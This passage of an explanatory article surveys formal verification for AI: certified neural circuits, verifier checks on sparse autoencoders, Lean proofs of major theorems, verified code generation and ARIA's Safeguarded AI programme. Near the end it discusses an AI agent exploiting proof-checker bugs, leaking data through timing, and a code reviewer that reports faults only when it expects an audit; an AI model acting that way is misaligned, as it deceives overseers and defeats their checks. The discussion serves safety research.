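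Researchers connected the whole network and a copy of the circuit to the same input, forming one larger network that an ordinary verifier can handle. If the verifier proves that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the circuit is robust to changes in the input.

The constant values raise another problem, because a circuit may match the network when every other unit is at 0 but fail when those units take values they have in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also define robustness to patching, which requires the circuit to give nearly the right output for any values of the other parts that some input in a region can produce. To check this, they give the two copies different inputs and set the other parts of the circuit's copy to the values those parts take in the full network.

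A circuit that includes the whole network always passes, so a useful circuit also has to be small. The obvious method is to remove one part at a time and keep each removal only if the verifier can still prove the property. Hadad and colleagues ran this search with samples and then with proofs, on networks from the verification literature. The parts were single neurons for handwritten digits and larger units called filters for the other pictures:

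| Pictures | Sampled circuits that were robust | Certified circuits that were robust | Time, sampled | Time, certified | Average parts, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 0.3 s | 612 s | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 0.1 s | 991 s | 28.9 and 29.6 |
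| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 and 6.8 |

The figure of 100 per cent follows from the method, because the search keeps only removals that pass the proof. The low figures for sampling mean that most circuits that matched the network on the sampled pictures stopped matching somewhere in the small region around those pictures. On average, the circuits needed only one to three more parts to be robust.

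The results for patching were similar. With the other parts set to 0, between 38 and 58 per cent of the circuits were robust, depending on the pictures. With average values instead, between 33 and 63 per cent were robust. The certified search again reached 100 per cent, and took from 3 minutes to an hour and a half per circuit.

These proofs cover small changes to particular images. They show that a circuit and a network give nearly the same output on those inputs, but not what any of the circuit's parts represent. They also don't show that the circuit is the only one that works, so the choice between rival circuits remains open.

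### Why small circuits are hard to find

"Small" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six parts, whose combined output always equals the input x₂. Part v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, and v₄ and v₅ each compute the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
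| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is not as small as possible, because v₁ still works after v₂ and v₃ are removed together. Testing one part at a time misses this, since removing any single part breaks the circuit.

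The stronger the requirement, the more proofs the search may need. Federico Adolfi and colleagues, who studied the computational complexity of circuit discovery, introduced quasi-minimal circuits because a program can find one quickly. Suppose the program removes a network's parts in a fixed order. The full network works and the empty one does not, so some removal must break the circuit. The program can find such a removal among 1,000 parts in about ten checks by repeatedly halving the stretch that contains it. Going through the parts one by one takes 1,000 checks, and making sure the result is locally minimal can take up to about a million, or 19 years at ten minutes a check.

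A single check can also be very hard. One can build a network that outputs 1 when a given logical formula is true and 0 when it is false, much as in the proof that network verification is NP-complete. A circuit with no parts always outputs 0, so it matches this network on every assignment of true and false to the formula's variables exactly when the formula can never be true. Certifying circuits is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can ever be true, though, as with verification in general, this concerns only the worst case.

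Finding the smallest circuit adds a search through all possible subsets of the network's parts. A network with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ subsets. Hadad and colleagues avoid trying them all by looking for small groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest set that includes a part from every group is therefore a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. Finding that set is another NP-complete problem, but modern solvers often manage it. In some runs, the circuit found by removing parts one at a time had exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have worked.

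This method requires that adding parts never breaks a working circuit. The six-part network does not meet this condition, because v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if circuits must be robust to both inputs and patching, the range of patched values is wide enough, and every combination of those values counts as possible. Stronger robustness requirements can therefore make small circuits easier to recognise, although each check takes longer.

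### A language model, one layer at a time

In September 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff) applied a verifier to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, two tools that people use to interpret language models. A transcoder is a related network that uses a few features to imitate one of the model's calculations. With both tools, people interpret the features of a substitute network, not those of the model itself.

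Ladner and Althoff first tested whether the features stay the same when the wording changes. In their example, a safety auditor blocks a request because its most active features concern growing a pathogen. After someone replaces a word with a synonym, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording in five models. Their measure of overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two identical lists score 1, and two lists that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. These are the results for sparse autoencoders, averaged over the layers:

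| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 |

A score of 0.13 means that only about five of the 20 features stayed on the list. GPT-2's transcoders scored 0.79 and its autoencoders 0.54, but for Gemma 2 the autoencoders scored higher. The researchers tried only some rewordings, and others could lower the scores further.

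A change in the features does not prove that the stand-in is at fault, because the model may be treating the new sentence differently. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of the sentences in which one word was replaced. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between the model and the stand-in directly. They fed the same values to both, subtracted one result from the other, and used a verifier to find an upper limit on the difference in any position (GPT-2 has 768 positions for each word or part of a word). Hadad and colleagues used a similar method, which also ran two networks side by side.

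For the sparse autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, the verifier proved a typical limit of less than 1. That is still a large gap, since rewording a sentence changes the model's own values by about as much. In later layers, both the proven limits and the differences found by direct searches for bad cases were larger, so looser limits don't fully explain the wider gap. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the stand-ins in later layers are arguably too inaccurate to support meaningful interpretations.

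Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 lowered the proved limit by about 90 per cent. The new loss penalised the range of possible differences as well as the differences on examples. The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features at a time, about 14 on average, which makes its output easier to read.

Even so, the verifier could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay on the list under rewording. The retrained autoencoder follows the model much more closely, so Ladner and Althoff attribute much of this instability to GPT-2 itself. When a model's internal state changes with every synonym, the features of an accurate autoencoder will change too. An auditor who relies on a list of features would then need a more stable model as well as a better autoencoder.

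The proofs treat each layer separately. Ladner and Althoff ran reworded sentences through GPT-2, recorded the values that reached a layer, and drew a region around them. The verifier's limit holds for every point in that region. But nobody has proved that every rewording of a sentence produces values inside it, because the verifier's bounds still become too loose when the full set of rewordings is passed through the earlier layers.

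They propose to join the layers much as Floyd joined the steps of a program. Each block of the model would have a box of permitted input values. The verifier would prove that any input in one block's box produces an output in the next block's box, and that the stand-in is accurate throughout each box. If the first box contained all the rewordings, the guarantees would then cover the whole model. The boxes do not yet fit together. For the autoencoder at layer 6, the region the researchers can handle is about a fifth of the required size. Making the boxes larger loosens the limits on the gap, so they expect that developers may have to retrain the model's blocks too.

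Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write their proofs in Lean, which checked them. This makes the mathematics more certain but does not enlarge the regions the method covers. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. The researchers also verified stand-ins for the other four models, including the larger ones for Llama 3.2, but checking a model with trillions of weights layer by layer would be a much larger task.

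### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation founded by Paul Christiano, funded the work of Gross and colleagues on compact proofs. Its researchers have also argued for a weaker goal, because they consider proof too strict a standard for explanations. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed studying estimates that follow from an argument, as a theorem does, but can be revised in light of new evidence. They start from what they call the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as independent until a connection between them is found.

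The toy network shows how this could work. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and we want the variance of y, which measures how widely its values are spread. Each hidden unit has an average of 1/6 and a variance of 1/18. If h₁ and h₂ were independent, their variances would add up, so the first estimate for the variance of y is 1/9.

The analyst can now correct the estimate of 1/9 with the same internal fact that gave a short proof about y, which is that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. Their product is therefore always 0, but if they were independent, it would average 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The formula for the variance of a sum counts this difference twice, so the analyst subtracts 2/36 from 1/9 and gets 1/18, the correct answer.

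The approach is attractive because it addresses the unexplained errors that undermined the compact proofs. For a hundred errors of 0.01 with no known connection, the estimated total would be about 0.1, rather than the worst case of 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones of this kind might solve their problem.

Unlike a proved theorem, such an estimate can be wrong, and a new fact can overturn it. The logics that McCarthy and others developed for conclusions that "normally" hold allow the same kind of revision. The 2022 proposal also left open whether any precise procedure could make such estimates consistently without bad arguments distorting them.

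Misleading arguments are a concern if the person or AI system that supplies them has an interest in the result. The program of Wu and colleagues never guarantees more than the true accuracy, even if someone gives it a false explanation, and omitting a relevant fact can only weaken the guarantee. An estimate, however, can be too optimistic even if every reported fact is true, because someone may report only the connections that make a network look safer.

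It is also risky to assume independence in a trained network, because training adjusts all the weights together. In the toy network, two units that look unrelated when considered one at a time are tightly linked. An estimate that misses such a link may still predict well enough how often a network fails on ordinary inputs. It is much less useful against an attacker, who will search for inputs on which the errors all point the same way.

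## Is it enough to check what a network produces?

None of these methods can yet prove much about the internals of a leading AI system. But if such a system writes a mathematical proof, a checker can test the proof without access to the system's weights. The Logic Theorist already divided the work this way, between an unreliable search and a reliable test.

The same approach should work for any output that can come with a proof, such as a program. It needs a new proof for every output, whereas a network verifier tries to cover a whole set of inputs at once, but the network can be of any size or design, and nobody has to trust it.

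### Mathematics in 2026

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) shows how much faster people can now produce formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

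In October the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. In this classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages.

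Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The formalization had to depart from the published record in 34 notable places, most substantially on the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for this theorem and prove it a different way. Formal checking thus exposed errors that had survived the social process De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described.

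The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

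The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Torres also mentions a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, that appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Although Alpöge's proof was far longer, people could accept it in a day because they didn't have to read it.

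### What a reader must still inspect

People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right thing. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed what to ask about AI-written proofs in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One question is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Buzzard's example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

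Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean accepts it as a statement but will never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone added the condition n < 3, no value of n could meet both conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib well before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined the statement carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.

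That comparison is necessary because the Lean code that accompanies a paper may prove something other than the paper's theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with such code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

The definitions can also contain errors. The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups. He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

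A machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups is good evidence that the definitions in the theorem don't leave out a group. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by accident, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no proof of it could pass a sound checker. But a checked proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because such a definition makes the theorem easier to prove. If every finite group met the definition of one of the families, the theorem would be true but worthless.

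A reader also has to check which axioms a proof uses. Lean lets users add their own, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then derive it in one line. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and this list also shows whether the author left any steps unproved. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One is a form of the axiom of choice, and the other two concern when statements or objects count as equal.

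Finally, the checker's core may have bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to.

One defence is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also created a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That formal proof relies on set theory being consistent, which most mathematicians assume. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran con-leche and several other checkers on an inert copy of Alpöge's proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect the checkers.

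These checks do not explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein began a readable account with the help of three AI systems, but its 265-page second draft reduces the problem to thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the Lean proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed the same kinds of checks. Mathematicians who only need the theorem can already use it, and the shorter proof may make the ideas easier to extract.

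### Programs that come with proofs

Verified code generation applies the same method to software. As *P³* (2026) defines it, a language model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. A very small example in Lean looks like this:

```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_correct (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
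    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The top two lines are the program, which returns the larger of two natural numbers. The theorem states the specification that the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The last two lines are the proof, which splits into two cases, according to whether a ≤ b, and passes each to an automatic procedure for arithmetic.

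If the proof fails, Lean returns an error message, and the model can revise the program or the proof and try again. *P³* has the model plan the program and proof together before writing either, so that their structures match. For example, if a program works through a list from the front, a proof by induction is usually easier if it follows the same order.

A model can also write the specification, but a proof then gives much less assurance unless somebody checks what the model wrote. Suppose the model leaves out the final condition above. A program that returns a + b then meets the specification, because the sum of two natural numbers is at least as large as either of them. Lean would verify this program even though it gives 7 as the larger of 3 and 4.

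Translation can cause similar errors. Most software is not written in Lean, so someone has to translate the program or its requirements. Lean's natural numbers do not include negative ones, and subtraction stops at zero, so 5 − 8 = 0. Suppose a bank requires that

new balance = old balance − withdrawal,

and a model translates the amounts as natural numbers. A program that pays out £8 from an account holding £5 and sets the balance to 0 now satisfies the formal requirement. *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that translations by language models may drift in meaning. Its own method converts programs from the language Rust into Lean mechanically, which keeps a closer connection to the original code. But someone still has to state correctly what the code should do.

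The benchmark in *P³* uses real open-source software and checks each specification in three ways. The specification must be consistent with the original program's behaviour. It must also reject altered programs that behave differently, so replacing "the larger of a and b" with a + b would expose the missing condition in the example above. Finally, a language model checks whether the specification is trivial or irrelevant. Because the original program serves as the reference, a specification can pass all three checks and still require that program's bugs.

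Two recent benchmarks give a model a specification and require it to write both the program and the proof. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published the first in 2025, with more than 12,000 specifications. Haoyu Zhao and colleagues published the second, AlgoVeri, in early 2026, and it uses the same 77 classical algorithms in three languages. Success rates depend heavily on the programming language.

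| Language | Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | AlgoVeri, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 40% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 44% | 25% |
| Lean | 27% | 8% |

Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to a solver, while Lean needs more of it written out, which probably explains much of the difference. AlgoVeri uses different tasks, so its lower figures don't mean that models got worse. Both sets of results are older than the AI work on Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, so the best current systems would probably do much better in Lean.

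CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark, also required the model to write the specification and prove it equivalent to one that people had prepared. Models completed the whole process for only one of 161 problems. This result is also old, but better proof-writing alone will not remove the difficulty, because a model must first work out what the person wanted.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

David Dalrymple and colleagues extended this approach from programs to actions in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose surrounding an untrusted AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier must produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

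Suppose an AI system controls the flow of water into a 100-litre tank. In the world model, people use between 2 and 5 litres a minute, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. The tank now contains 95 litres, and the system proposes to add 8 litres in the next minute. The level could reach 95 + 8 − 2 = 101 litres, so the verifier rejects the proposal. If the system proposes 6 litres instead, the level can't exceed 99, so the verifier accepts. The verifier needs no information about how the system chose either number.

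But if someone blocks the outlet, people can't use any water, and adding 6 litres brings the level to 101. The tank overflows even though the proof was valid. Similarly, a proof about the early-warning system at Thule would not have accounted for the moon.

Andrew Dickson's criticism of such proposals, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), centers on this kind of gap. Dickson argues that nobody has adequate models of the threats people fear most from AI, such as engineered pathogens. Modeling a pathogen's effects would require predicting how human bodies and whole societies respond, and in Dickson's view nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. AI might eventually help scientists build better models, but Dickson expects this help to come too late.

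Proponents reply that an incomplete model can still support a guarantee if it allows for what nobody knows. If the tank's designers assume that people use anywhere from 0 to 5 litres a minute, the verifier will let the system add at most 5 litres, and a blocked outlet can't cause an overflow. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis, calls for models that can express both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty whose probabilities are unknown. It also proposes monitoring whether observations still fit the model. A monitor on the tank could detect that use has dropped below 2 litres and hand control to a simple backup system.

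Wider ranges make a system safer but less useful. For a tank, a wider range leaves a little capacity unused. For a new molecule, a range wide enough to cover everything biologists don't know might almost always include serious harm, and the verifier would then reject nearly everything. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger for biology and society than for engineered systems. Ammann accepts that scientific modelling, for example of epidemics or economies, may require checking for consistency instead of correctness.

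### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple led it at first and is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann is its director.

The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely, and AI had improved faster than expected. ARIA therefore cancelled the programme's machine learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools that any capable AI agent can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

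ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also reports that the agency dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes, though existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will continue to their planned end. Its new focus is cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams either to build and verify security-critical components or to test them by attacking them. Verified components such as the seL4 kernel have already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

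ARIA's stated reason for the change is the speed of AI progress, not Dickson's criticism. But the change moves the programme towards problems where that criticism is weakest, because a model of a computer system mostly has to describe things that people designed.

Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proof work. The programme is therefore also developing ways to help write and audit both, for example by showing people counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

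For systems too complicated for an ordinary proof, Ammann proposes neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence guarantees a property. One example is a function that keeps decreasing as a system approaches a stable state, like the decreasing quantity that Floyd used to prove that programs finish. AI can search for a certificate, and a small, trusted checker can test it. If the certificate is itself a neural network, the checker still has to verify a network, but that network can be much smaller than the AI system that found it.

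### What output checks cannot reach

Suppose a patient asks a language model whether to have an operation. A program can check the arithmetic in a drug dose or confirm that a cited study exists, but nobody has written a formal condition that good advice must meet. A concept-based specification could require the answer to discuss the risks, but a misleading answer can discuss them too.

Actions may also lack a formal condition for success. A company might tell an AI agent to settle a dispute with a supplier. A program can confirm that both sides signed an agreement, but not that the terms were sensible or that the agent treated the supplier fairly. The company could forbid the agent to share certain documents, much as Weld and Etzioni protected files. But the agent could still reveal the documents' contents in its own words, and checking for that would require a formal account of what a message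 implies to its reader.

Even a good specification usually permits many outputs. Two programs can return the same correct results while one runs slightly longer whenever a particular number is in the data. An outsider who times that program can learn something about the data. Programmers can add a timing requirement once they have thought of this problem, but until then a model can leak information through a program that passes every check.

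A model's reasons for writing a proof do not affect whether the proof is valid, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as sound if Claude had written it for a bad reason. Reasons matter when people have to rely on outputs they can't check, because a model's reasons influence what it will do then. Ammann acknowledges that even in formal verification, the usefulness of AI depends on how aligned and reliable the models are.

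Suppose two models review code for faults that have no formal definition, such as misleading documentation. One reports every fault it finds. The other reports them only when it predicts that a person will check its work. The two models produce the same reports in every audited case, so auditing cannot distinguish them. Researchers could try to deceive the second model about when an audit will happen, but this would fail if the model recognised the test. They would then have to find out whether its internals represent the chance of an audit, and whether that representation affects what it reports.
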